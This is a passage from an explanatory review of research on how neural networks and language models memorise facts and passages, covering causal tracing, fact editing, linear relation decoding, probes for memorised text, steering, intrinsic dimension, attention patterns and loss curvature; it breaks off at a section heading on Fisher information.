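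The two groups also define memorisation differently. Noroozizadeh and colleagues use it to mean fitting associations that cannot be predicted from the rest of the data, while Wang and colleagues use it to mean whatever a model knows about its training examples beyond the grammar. The path-star network memorises its edges under either definition, so memorisation and global geometry can coexist.

The two results also measure different things, since the path-star result concerns distances between the embeddings of real nodes and the grammar result concerns the space between words. If the 50 embeddings of a category became nearly orthogonal, their average would be about a seventh as long as each embedding and unlike any input in training. The structure between words could then disappear even if the words kept their categories. Wang and colleagues do not report whether this happened. They also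 trained without weight decay and with separate input and output embeddings. On the small ring, weight decay strengthened the geometry where it was weak, and separate embeddings are one of the conditions that produce zigzags.

The studies also seem to conflict on the order of events. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that lookup comes first and geometry later, whereas in the grammar study the general structure comes first. But the two-step lookup table formed in a network whose frozen embeddings ruled out anything else, so it shows how quickly a lookup can form, not that an ordinary network has to go through that stage.

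The most likely explanation is that a global arrangement lasts when it helps the model store the content, and that long training can erode it when the remaining content is random. Even then, erosion isn't inevitable, as the random car labels show. A test would be to add random edges to a path-star graph, a few at a time, and check whether the paths stay clustered.

### How far this applies to language models

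In all the graph and grammar experiments, each item is a single token, and a relation is one token following another. In real text, a name often spans several tokens, and the same fact can be stated in many ways. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that extending their findings to natural language is far from straightforward, and they have not tested large models or large-scale pretraining. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in real models the geometry may form in the middle layers, once a model has combined the tokens of a name. Evidence is mixed on whether language models can chain facts without writing out the steps, for example to give the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace.

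The largest grammar model had also seen its data unusually often, about 600 times, by the time its structure had visibly weakened. The MIT licence may appear thousands of times in a language model's training data, but a recollected passage appears at most five times in the same wording. The erosion that Wang and colleagues observed is therefore more plausible for heavily repeated text than for rare text. None of the networks had to reproduce a long passage either, so the results are more relevant to factual than to verbatim memorisation.

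The small models provide a prediction about damage. In a lookup table, interference comes from unrelated embeddings, so damage should produce arbitrary wrong answers, whereas in a geometry the wrong answers should be near neighbours of the right ones. For example, slight damage to the weights of a model that stores capitals geometrically would be more likely to make it replace Canberra with Sydney or Wellington than with a random city.

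## How trained models hold facts

In the small networks, a fact could be stored in only one or two places. A large language model has dozens of layers and far too many weights to inspect one by one. To find out how it recalls a fact, researchers disable or replace parts of the computation while it runs and check whether the model still gives the answer. Most of these experiments change activations, not weights, so they give only indirect evidence of how a fact would withstand damage to the weights.

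### From "France" to "Paris"

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model makes its prediction at the last token, "is". Information about France has to get there from the token "France", and only attention moves information between positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced this process in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). The paper used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly.

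The process starts at the subject, where the hidden state gains information related to the subject. Geva and colleagues showed this by applying the model's output layer to that hidden state to get a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Most of this information comes from the early MLP layers. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token cut the share of related words by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

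The last position then takes in the relation ("capital of") and, some layers later, the answer. When Geva and colleagues blocked its attention to the words outside the subject, the probability of the answer fell by 35–45%. Blocking its attention to the subject in higher layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Attention does more than copy the subject's hidden state. At extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words read from that hidden state, but first in the attention layer's output. At least one attention layer ranked the final answer first in 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, while at least one MLP layer did so in 31%. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head linked the subject to the answer, so attention weights appear to hold some facts too.

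### Key-value memories, knowledge neurons and causal tracing

The idea that MLP layers store facts is older. In 2021, Geva and other co-authors proposed that an MLP layer works as a key-value memory. Leaving out some details, its output can be written as

m(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where x is the vector that enters the layer, the keys kᵢ and values vᵢ are rows and columns of its two weight matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function. If x resembles a key, the layer adds the matching value to the residual stream. A key that responds to "France" might have a value that makes "Paris" more probable. This resembles the lookup table from the small networks, except that training also sets the keys.

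Each term in the sum is one neuron. Dai and colleagues searched for "knowledge neurons" that express a particular fact, and tested the candidates by turning their activations up or down to see whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the hidden states that carry a fact. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then repeats the noisy run but restores the original values at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the tracing effect. On average, it was largest in the early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token.

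The same paper introduced ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer, such as a different city for the Space Needle. The edits worked best at the subject's last token and in middle layers, matching the tracing results. The paper presented this as confirmation that the MLP layers there store the fact.

### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

That agreement held for averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked 652 facts in GPT-J one at a time. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers people usually edit, for example in layers 16 to 20. Editing at layer 6 still achieved 99% of the possible increase in the probability of the new answer, and editing at every other tested layer except the last achieved over 96%. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was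 slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is weak evidence of where the original fact was stored. This holds even if edits succeeded so often that there was little variation left to explain. An edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it, because every layer adds to the same residual stream and later layers work with whatever they receive. Similarly, turning down a knowledge neuron may weaken an answer either because the neuron stores the fact or because it supports a step that recall depends on.

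Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the steps by which a model retrieves a fact, using 2,000 facts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first copied the subject's hidden state from one layer to all later layers, and found the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen. They then tested which of the earlier layers were necessary by feeding the others hidden states from a different subject. For Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they used states from a prompt about Bill Gates.

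Recalling a fact nearly always required several layers. In Qwen, 79% of the paths the search found skipped at least one layer, but in Llama only 33% did, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better. When the search could use deeper layers, it found a different working path for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds because it disrupts a step needed for recall, which may not be where the model stores the fact.

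The alternative paths might help a fact survive damage to a single layer. However, Hochman and colleagues do not know whether a model uses these paths when nobody interferes with it, and they did not change any weights. Damage spread over all layers, such as from rounding every weight, would affect both paths.

The role of early MLP layers also varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. Early MLP layers mattered most in GPT and Llama models, as expected, but in Qwen models the largest effects came from early attention layers. Replacing the attention outputs with noisy ones hardly reduced the effect in Qwen, but setting them to zero impaired recall. Choe and colleagues trust the second result because they think the noise left too much of the attention signal intact.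 A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern as Qwen, but it is a distilled Qwen model, so it adds little independent evidence.

### One linear map for many facts

If the hidden state at "France" already contains the capital, reading it out may be simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map per relation is enough:

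o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W describes how o changes when s changes slightly, averaged over eight example subjects. The vector b is a constant offset, and β is a scaling factor that corrects for W being too small.

Suppose the hidden state of France is (1, 0, 3), that of Japan is (0, 1, 7), and W keeps the first two numbers and drops the third. With β = 1 and b = 0, the same map takes France to (1, 0), which stands for Paris, and Japan to (0, 1), which stands for Tokyo. Adding (−1, 1, 0) to the hidden state of France gives (0, 1, 3), which changes the answer to Tokyo. The third number, which might hold the country's population, stays the same.

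Hernandez and colleagues therefore used two measures. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same first token. Causality is the share of attempts in which changing s, as in the example, makes the full model give the intended new answer. They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, including some that are not facts, such as the usual colour of a fruit. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model on most subjects. For company CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. A model can therefore recall a set of facts without storing them in a form that one linear map can read.

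The maps can also reveal facts that are missing from the output. Hernandez and colleagues misled GPT-J by stating a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asking it to complete the sentence again. GPT-J gave the true answer on only 2% of these prompts, but a linear map applied to its hidden state at the subject's last mention ranked the true answer first on 54%. When a model answers wrongly after damage to its weights, the fact may likewise still be in its hidden states.

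### How linear structure depends on frequency

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why some relations have a linear map and others do not. They studied 24 factual relations in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, whose training data are public. For the OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

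Causality correlated strongly with how often a relation's subjects and answers appeared together on average (r = 0.82), and less strongly with counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). It consistently exceeded 0.9 once that average reached about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Whether a relation reached that count early or late in training made little difference. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to be sure.

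These thresholds are averages over a relation, and they predict whether a linear map exists, not whether the model knows the fact. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, but the causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because that would require training new models with altered frequencies.

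Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, suggest that a linear map works better for some relations than others because the answer is more prominent in the subject's hidden state. In OLMo-3-7B, a linear map matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. To measure prominence, they took each subject's hidden state, estimated what the model would say after a neutral phrase ("France is known for"), and checked how highly this estimate ranked the answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations, the ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with how often the linear map matched the model's answer, although the estimate used no information about the relation. This is compatible with an effect of frequency, since an answer that often appears with its subject in training could well become prominent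 in the subject's hidden state.

The standard test data also has flaws. Many universities have names that begin with "University", so a map can score well at predicting where people studied by giving only that word. Some names lead the model to the wrong subject. The hidden state for the star "rho01 Cnc" was linked to machining, because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. The poor results for stars may therefore be partly due to their names.

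How often a fact appears in training affects both whether a model recalls it and how the model stores it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that the quality of models' recall of scholarly references rises along an S-shaped curve with model size and the topic's frequency in training. For rare topics, models invent plausible references, and for common ones recall levels off near its maximum. The curve explained about 60% of the variation across 16 models. Rare facts may also be easier to damage, and models lose some of them after an edit based on loss curvature.

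### Directions for recall and reasoning

The linear maps concern particular relations. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a single direction in the residual stream that separates recall in general from reasoning. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two groups of questions. One group needed mostly recall ("What is the capital city of the USA?"), and the other needed mostly reasoning ("What is the answer of (5 + 2) * 3?"). At each layer they computed

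r = (mean hidden state on reasoning questions) − (mean hidden state on recall questions)

taking the hidden state at the last token of the question. The two groups separated clearly along r in the middle layers, in both English and Chinese.

Hong and colleagues tested whether the direction affects behaviour by adding a multiple of r to the hidden states while the model answered. They pushed the states towards reasoning on the reasoning tests and away from it on the recall tests, and chose the size of the push using separate validation questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the push. PopQA tests factual recall, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro is a broad exam that the researchers split into recall and reasoning questions.

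| Model | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, recall | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 33.4 → 35.6 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 30.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 → 30.9 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 19.2 → 20.1 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

The gains on PopQA, the purest test of factual recall here, were at most 2.2 points. Most of the large gains were on MMLU-Pro, which also supplied questions used to find the direction.

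The direction appears to mark the kind of task, with little evidence that it marks memorised items. Hong and colleagues define memorisation as poor generalisation to altered versions of a problem, which differs from both verbatim and factual memorisation. They sorted the MMLU-Pro questions by asking GPT-4o to give each a reasoning score, with instructions to add 0.5 if the question contained numbers or percentages. The direction may therefore partly reflect the presence of numbers. Three of the authors scored 100 questions themselves and largely agreed with GPT-4o, but they followed the same instructions.

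Pushing the models away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K problems in training and were partly recalling the answers, but they did not check the training data. A direct test of memory for individual items would compare questions the model had seen in training with unseen questions of the same kind and difficulty.

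### Facts and passages

Recalling the capital of France takes one lookup that starts from the subject. Many wordings lead to the same hidden state at "France", and the answer can be a single token. Most of the experiments above score only the first token of the answer, so "Wash" counts as "Washington". Reciting the MIT licence takes a long series of predictions, each of which depends on the exact words before it. Most of those words have no subject whose attributes the model could look up.

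The two kinds of recall still share some mechanisms. Geva and colleagues cite work by Haviv and others, who found that early MLP layers are also crucial when a model completes a memorised idiom. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), describes evidence that models can assemble a memorised passage from partly overlapping versions in the training data, not only from exact copies. Different wordings can therefore strengthen both kinds of memory, but a model reciting a passage must still choose one wording at each token.

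## What marks a memorised passage in the hidden states

A language model computes a hidden state for every token, whether it is reciting the MIT licence or writing something new. If reciting leaves a recognisable mark in those states, researchers could detect memorised text without extracting it, and could check whether the mark survives a change to the weights. They have looked for one in the directions and dimensionality of hidden states and in attention patterns. Finding a mark would not by itself show how the model stores a passage. A classifier may also be detecting something other than memorisation, such as the formulaic wording that tends to be more common in memorised text.

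### A probe tested on unseen passages

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input. Training one to tell the MIT licence from another text is easy, but the probe may learn only the words of the licence. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, therefore trained a probe on several memorised passages and tested it on one that was not in its training data.

Rupa and Andy used five to eight short passages per model. Four of the eight for Pythia-70M are software licences, and the others include the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" and a standard line of Python. A passage qualified if Pythia-70M gave its tokens a typical probability of at least 14%, which is a much looser test than exact reproduction. Each passage also had two paraphrases in the same style, which the model predicted poorly. For the MIT licence, which begins "Permission is hereby granted", the paraphrases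 begin "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions" and "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently". To get several examples of each text, they put 24 different neutral openings in front of it and recorded the hidden state at the last token.

With eight passages, they trained the probe on seven of them and their first paraphrases, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this until every pair had been left out once. They compared the average accuracy with two baselines. Shuffling the labels during training gives about 0.5, as guessing would. The other baseline is more demanding: the probe has to tell the first paraphrases from the second ones. The model has memorised neither, so any success there comes from differences in wording. The gap attributed to memorisation is

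gap = (accuracy on memorised passage v. paraphrase) − (accuracy on paraphrase v. paraphrase)

At the last layer of Pythia-70M, the two accuracies were 0.992 and 0.455, a gap of +0.537.

| Model | Parameters | Passages | Mean gap across layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 8 | +0.347 | +0.537 (layer 6) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 7 | +0.191 | +0.449 (layer 21) |
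| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 5 | +0.297 | +0.471 (layer 11) |

Rupa and Andy also built a larger pool for Pythia-70M from its training data, the Pile. They sampled 4,000 documents, kept the 30 whose continuations the model predicted best, and took controls from the bottom of the same ranking. Given the true text up to each point, the model correctly predicted 98% of the tokens in the 30 continuations, compared with 35% in the controls. The gap peaked at +0.413 and was not due to any single passage.

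### What else the probe could be reading

Running a passage with 24 openings does not give 24 independent examples. In GPT-2 Medium, resampling the openings moved the mean gap only between +0.184 and +0.203, but across the seven passages it ranged from +0.095 to +0.250. The gap is even less stable in Pythia-70M, where dropping the line of Python from the pool of eight moved the largest gap from layer 6 to layer 4 and cut the gap at layer 6 from +0.537 to +0.241.

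The gap also appears in an untrained network, which is a more serious problem for the probe. Rupa and Andy ran the same test on Pythia-70M with random weights and got a mean gap of +0.188, compared with +0.323 for the trained model on the same seven passages. A network with random weights has memorised nothing, so nearly three fifths of the average gap must come from the texts themselves and the way any such network mixes their tokens. The untrained network's mean gap is also about as large as GPT-2 Medium's. With random weights, the gap was largest at layer 1 (+0.327) and had vanished by layer 6 (−0.042), while in the trained model it peaked at layer 4 (+0.643). The gaps in the middle and later layers are therefore much better evidence of memorisation than the averages.

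The paraphrases may explain part of the remaining gap. "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions" is an odd sentence, and a model may represent odd sentences differently from natural ones whether or not it has memorised anything. Comparing two paraphrases can't reveal this, because both are odd. The 30 passages from the Pile avoid this problem because their controls are also natural text, but they are the most predictable passages in the sample, and 28 of them come from the code-hosting site GitHub. Repetitive code can be predictable without being memorised, like the number series that GPT-2 completed without having seen them.

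In a stricter control, where memorised and unmemorised continuations shared the same opening and used similar tokens, the probe's accuracy on unseen examples fell to between 0.59 and 0.73 across the layers of Pythia-70M. The probe still detects some signal beyond vocabulary, but it is far weaker than the headline figures suggest.

The mark also did not appear in every kind of memorised text, so it is not a general sign that a model can recite a passage. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a secret string until it gave the string a very high probability. A probe trained on the natural passages, such as licences and boilerplate, did no better than chance on the secret at nearly every layer. Five secrets added in this way had no detectable mark in common either.

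### Removing the direction

A probe can detect something that plays no part in recall. To test this, Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the hidden states at layer 4 of Pythia-70M:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Let h be the hidden state and w the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The intervention removes the part of h that lies along w, so if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). This reduced the gap at that layer from +0.643 to +0.161. The log-probability of the memorised passages fell by between 0.053 and 0.116 nats (natural-log units) per token, and that of other text fell by 0.025. The researchers conclude that the direction the probe reads is separate from the mechanism that produces the text.

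A loss of 0.116 nats per token lowers each token's probability by only about 11%, but it makes a 32-token continuation about 40 times less probable. The memorised passages also lost two to five times as much as ordinary text. The signal partly returned by layer 6, so later layers could have used a rebuilt version of it. The experiment does show that a large drop in what a probe can read at one layer need not cause a large drop in recall. Rupa and Andy also trained Pythia-70M to remove differences along the probe's direction at every layer, which cut recall by 3.25 nats per token and raised perplexity on other text (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) from 191 to 216.

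### Directions chosen to change the output

A direction that is good for detecting memorised text may be poor for suppressing it. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use separate directions for the two jobs. They begin by comparing the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question, and compute for each token

ω = log p(token | model) − log p(token | reference)

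Suppose the training data contain "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models expect "is" after "phone number", so ω is close to zero there. Only the model that has memorised the number gives its digits a high probability, so ω is large for the digits. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive difference. A passage that a model recites word for word can thus consist largely of tokens that it would have predicted without memorising the passage.

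While the model runs, the method compares each hidden state h with a detection direction u and intervenes only if the response exceeds a threshold. In the basic version, it subtracts β(u·h)v, where β sets the strength and v is a direction chosen to make the high-ω tokens less probable. With the intervention, Pythia-6.9B exactly reproduced 6.96% of a set of its training passages, down from 89.31%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.46 to 29.15, so the intervention also made ordinary prediction considerably worse.

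Two older methods in the same comparison switch off selected parts of the network. They cut the share to 33.46% and 30.30%, while perplexity fell slightly. This is better evidence that recall can be partly separated from general ability, although perplexity is a broad average and could fall even if a particular skill were damaged.

### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

If a model had a feature for reciting, one could find it with a sparse autoencoder and turn it down. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, steered Gemma-2-9B with randomly chosen features. They asked the model for the first lines of 40 well-known books and measured how much of the true opening its answer reproduced in the right order. In each of 100 runs, they picked one of three layers, one of that layer's 131,072 features, and a steering strength between −100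 and 100. They then added the feature's direction to the activations, multiplied by the steering strength and by the feature's largest recorded activation.

Suri and colleagues found no feature that was specific to memorisation. Whichever feature they used, recall dropped sharply once its strength exceeded about 50 in either direction. One feature responded to references to cats. When they pushed it to +75 and asked for the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model wrote about the word "meow".

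The steering did a lot of other damage. It raised the perplexity of the model's output to an average of 1.9 times that of the unsteered model. It also made paraphrasing worse. The score on METEOR, which measures how well a paraphrase matches a human one, fell from 33.6 to 21.9 with steering at layer 31 and to 13.9 at layer 9. Suri and colleagues recommend steering at later layers for this reason.

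A push that works in almost any direction doesn't show where the text is stored, just as an edit that works at almost any layer doesn't. The result is also weak evidence that no memorisation feature exists, because 100 runs could test at most 100 of about 393,000 features, and another autoencoder might not have found the same ones.

### Intrinsic dimension

Besides single directions, a set of hidden states can be described by its intrinsic dimension, which is how many numbers are needed to give a position within the set. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube takes up three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because two numbers are enough to give any position on it. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) estimates an intrinsic dimension of about 5 to 38 for hidden states in models whose vectors have between 768 and 4,096 numbers.

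One common method, TwoNN, estimates it from distances alone. For each point, let r₁ be the distance to its nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to the next nearest. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows roughly as rᵈ. The chance that r₂ is more than twice r₁ is then 2⁻ᵈ, which is a half on a line, a quarter on a surface and about 1 in 500 in nine dimensions. In high dimensions, the two neighbours are almost always at nearly the same distance. This gives the estimate

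d ≈ 1 / (average of ln(r₂/r₁))

An average of 0.48 gives about 2 dimensions, and an average of 0.11 gives about 9.

Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, treated each passage as a cloud of points, one per token, and estimated its intrinsic dimension. This was 2.08 for a website's privacy notice and 9.07 for a travel writer's description of a lake with hippos and crocodiles. He then tested whether four GPT-Neo models, with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters, could complete such passages word for word. All the passages were 150 tokens long, and he grouped them by their number of copies in the training data.

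Among passages with fewer than 10 copies, all four models memorised higher-dimensional ones less often. With 10 to 99 copies, the larger models showed the same pattern more weakly, while the small models memorised higher-dimensional passages slightly more often. With 100 or more copies, dimension made almost no difference. Arnold suggests that small models memorise what they cannot compress, but he did not test this.

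The points came from BERT, a separate language model, so the dimension describes the text, not how GPT-Neo represents it. Arnold also counted only exact copies. A privacy notice probably has thousands of near-copies on other websites and the travel description very few, so GPT-Neo may have been trained on more near-copies of the low-dimensional passages. His result helps predict which rare passages a model will memorise, but it is not evidence about how the model stores them.

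### Geometry over the course of pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the models' own hidden states at many points in training. They took the last-layer hidden state at the final token of 15,000 web texts and calculated how much these states varied along each of their main directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i, the effective rank is

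RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions have equal shares of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, although the states still vary in four directions. A second measure, αReQ, describes how quickly the variance declines from the largest direction to the smallest. It assumes that the variance along direction i is proportional to i^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the largest, and with α = 2, a hundredth. A larger α therefore usually goes with a lower effective rank.

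The loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, but the geometry went through three phases in both the OLMo and the Pythia models:

- In the warm-up phase, the hidden states quickly collapsed onto a few directions.
- In what Li and colleagues call the entropy-seeking phase, they spread out again and the effective rank grew two- to threefold.
- In the compression-seeking phase, the variance became concentrated in the main directions and the effective rank fell.

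They link the entropy-seeking phase to memorisation. They measure memorisation by the rank correlation between the probabilities that the language model and an n-gram model give to answers in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The n-gram model finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it there. In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, this correlation rose through the entropy-seeking phase, peaked near its end and then levelled off or declined slightly.

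A high correlation means that the model has learned which words tend to follow which in its training data. A model can learn this without being able to reproduce any passage, so the correlation does not measure verbatim memorisation. It does not measure factual memorisation either, because the share of TriviaQA questions that the models answered correctly rose mostly in the compression-seeking phase, after the correlation had levelled off. If memorisation means recalling facts, the phases suggest the opposite link, between memorisation and compression.

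Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model, but only when some tokens were much more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. The common tokens separated early, and the representation expanded. The rare tokens then had to share directions already in use, and the effective rank fell. Language models meet both conditions, so the phases could arise without any special process for memorising.

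In one experiment, Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions of the hidden states with the most variance. Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about what guessing would give. Removing the top directions instead made little difference. The information needed for the answers must therefore lie largely in directions with less variance, so a summary of the main directions would miss it. Li and colleagues did not run this experiment on memorised passages, and they describe their findings as mainly correlational.

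### Attention patterns

To reproduce a passage, a model has to carry information from the opening to the continuation, which only attention can do. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) looked for signs of this in Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. For a passage of 64 tokens, each attention head produces a 64 × 64 table of how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. They treated these tables as images and trained convolutional networks to sort the passages into categories.

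If a set of categories reflects real differences in attention, a classifier should be able to learn it. Dentan and colleagues compared 54 sets by the F1 score of each set's worst category. F1 combines how many members of a category the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category. The division into recited, reconstructed, recollected and non-memorised passages scored 64.7%. Recollected passages, which have few copies and no template, were the hardest to identify. The classifiers labelled 67% of them correctly but mistook 18% for reconstructed passages and 9% for recited ones.

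The best set had three categories and scored 89.0%:

- **Guessed** passages follow a template, or their continuation overlaps heavily with their opening.
- **Recalled** passages are all the other extractable ones.
- **Non-memorised** passages are not extractable.

A build file from the Kubernetes software project used to count as recollected because it has five copies in the training data and no simple template. But its lines are nearly identical, so the model can guess each one by copying most of the previous line.

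Most of the improvement came from merging the recited and recollected passages, which gave 87.7% even with the old definition of a template. Fewer categories make sorting easier, but the three-way division still did better than the best four-way one after an adjustment for chance (83.6% v. 63.7%). Dentan and colleagues conclude that the number of copies of a text does not change how a model memorises it, and that memorisation after a few exposures may be an illusion.

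The first conclusion is plausible for attention, but Dentan and colleagues' classifiers did not look at the MLP layers. Two passages can also have the same attention pattern and differ in how well they withstand damage. The second conclusion goes too far, because a recollected passage may depend on the same mechanism as a licence with 1,000 copies and still be memorised. The classifiers may also have recognised kinds of text, since the passages in each category were drawn at random and not matched for content.

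Dentan and colleagues then traced which parts of the attention tables the classifiers relied on. In the largest model, the tables from about layer 6 mattered most for guessed passages. Diagonal lines in these tables show the continuation attending to similar text in the opening. The last layer, where each token attends mainly to the few before it, mattered most for recalled passages, and the middle layers mattered most for non-memorised text. The parts that help a classifier may not be the ones the language model needs. Dentan and colleagues did not test this by disabling parts of the model, but they cite work by Menta and others, who reduced verbatim memorisation by disabling attention in the highest layers and found that this preserved general performance.

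### When recall goes and the trace remains

Dimension, effective rank and attention patterns are known only as correlates of memorisation, because nobody changed them to test the effect on recall. The steering experiments did change recall, but only by disturbing activations. Rupa and Andy also changed weights, in a four-layer transformer with about 810,000 parameters that had memorised the continuations of nine prefixes. The probe had to distinguish these prefixes from nine others.

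Editing the weights with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can change many associations at once, cut the probability of a memorised continuation from 0.978 to 0.000084, but the probe's best accuracy stayed at 1.000. In another experiment, the network was trained to imitate a second one that had seen all 18 prefixes, always with fresh random continuations, and so had nothing to memorise. This reduced the probability further, to 0.000026, without harming performance on other text. At layer 3, the probe still scored 0.922 on the imitator, compared with 0.589 on the network it had learned to imitate. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the text is the same for both networks and only their training histories differ. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar sequence for an invented grammar, with fine-tuning suppressing behaviour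 quickly while the representations drift slowly.

A probe that distinguishes memorised prefixes from others does not recover their continuations. Training may give a prefix an unusual hidden state that remains even after an edit has removed the continuation from the model. If the probe still detects that state, the edit has not returned the network to what it would have been without memorising the passage, but the continuation may still be gone.

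The evidence from real models is weaker. Rupa and Andy applied four published methods for removing memorised content to Pythia-70M, and the probe's accuracy at the last layer stayed between 0.857 and 0.929. They scored a probe that is always wrong the same as one that is always right, because its answers can be reversed. With only seven passages, this inflates the scores. A probe with no information would average 0.656, and its best score across layers 2 to 6 would reach 0.929 by chance about one time in 20.

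A direction found in one version of a model may also stop being the right one once the weights change. Hong and colleagues found that hidden states tended to lie further along their reasoning direction for questions that GPT-4o rated as needing more reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that such a direction can separate reasoning from recall, but points out that studying a model at one moment cannot show whether the direction stays the same after further training. If a probe fails after the weights change, researchers would have to train a new one to find out whether the mark has disappeared or only moved.

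Recall was not always easy to locate, even in tiny networks. Rupa and Andy trained eight such networks on one secret each and used causal tracing to choose which attention heads to edit. The number selected ranged from 1 to 17 out of 32, and the edits erased only four of the eight secrets. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, describes causal experiments in which verbatim memorisation required repetition and depended on general language ability, so researchers could not attribute it to specific weights alone.

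## Loss curvature in trained language models

Anyone who wants to remove memorised text from a language model by editing its weights must choose which of the billions of weights to change. Loss curvature can guide that choice by ranking directions in weight space according to how much the model's predictions depend on them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, researchers at the AI company Goodfire report that memorised text relies unusually heavily on the lowest-ranked, or flattest, directions. After they deleted those directions from three layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, it no longer recited most of the passages it had memorised. It also lost some of its factual knowledge and much of its ability to do arithmetic.

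### From the Hessian to Fisher information

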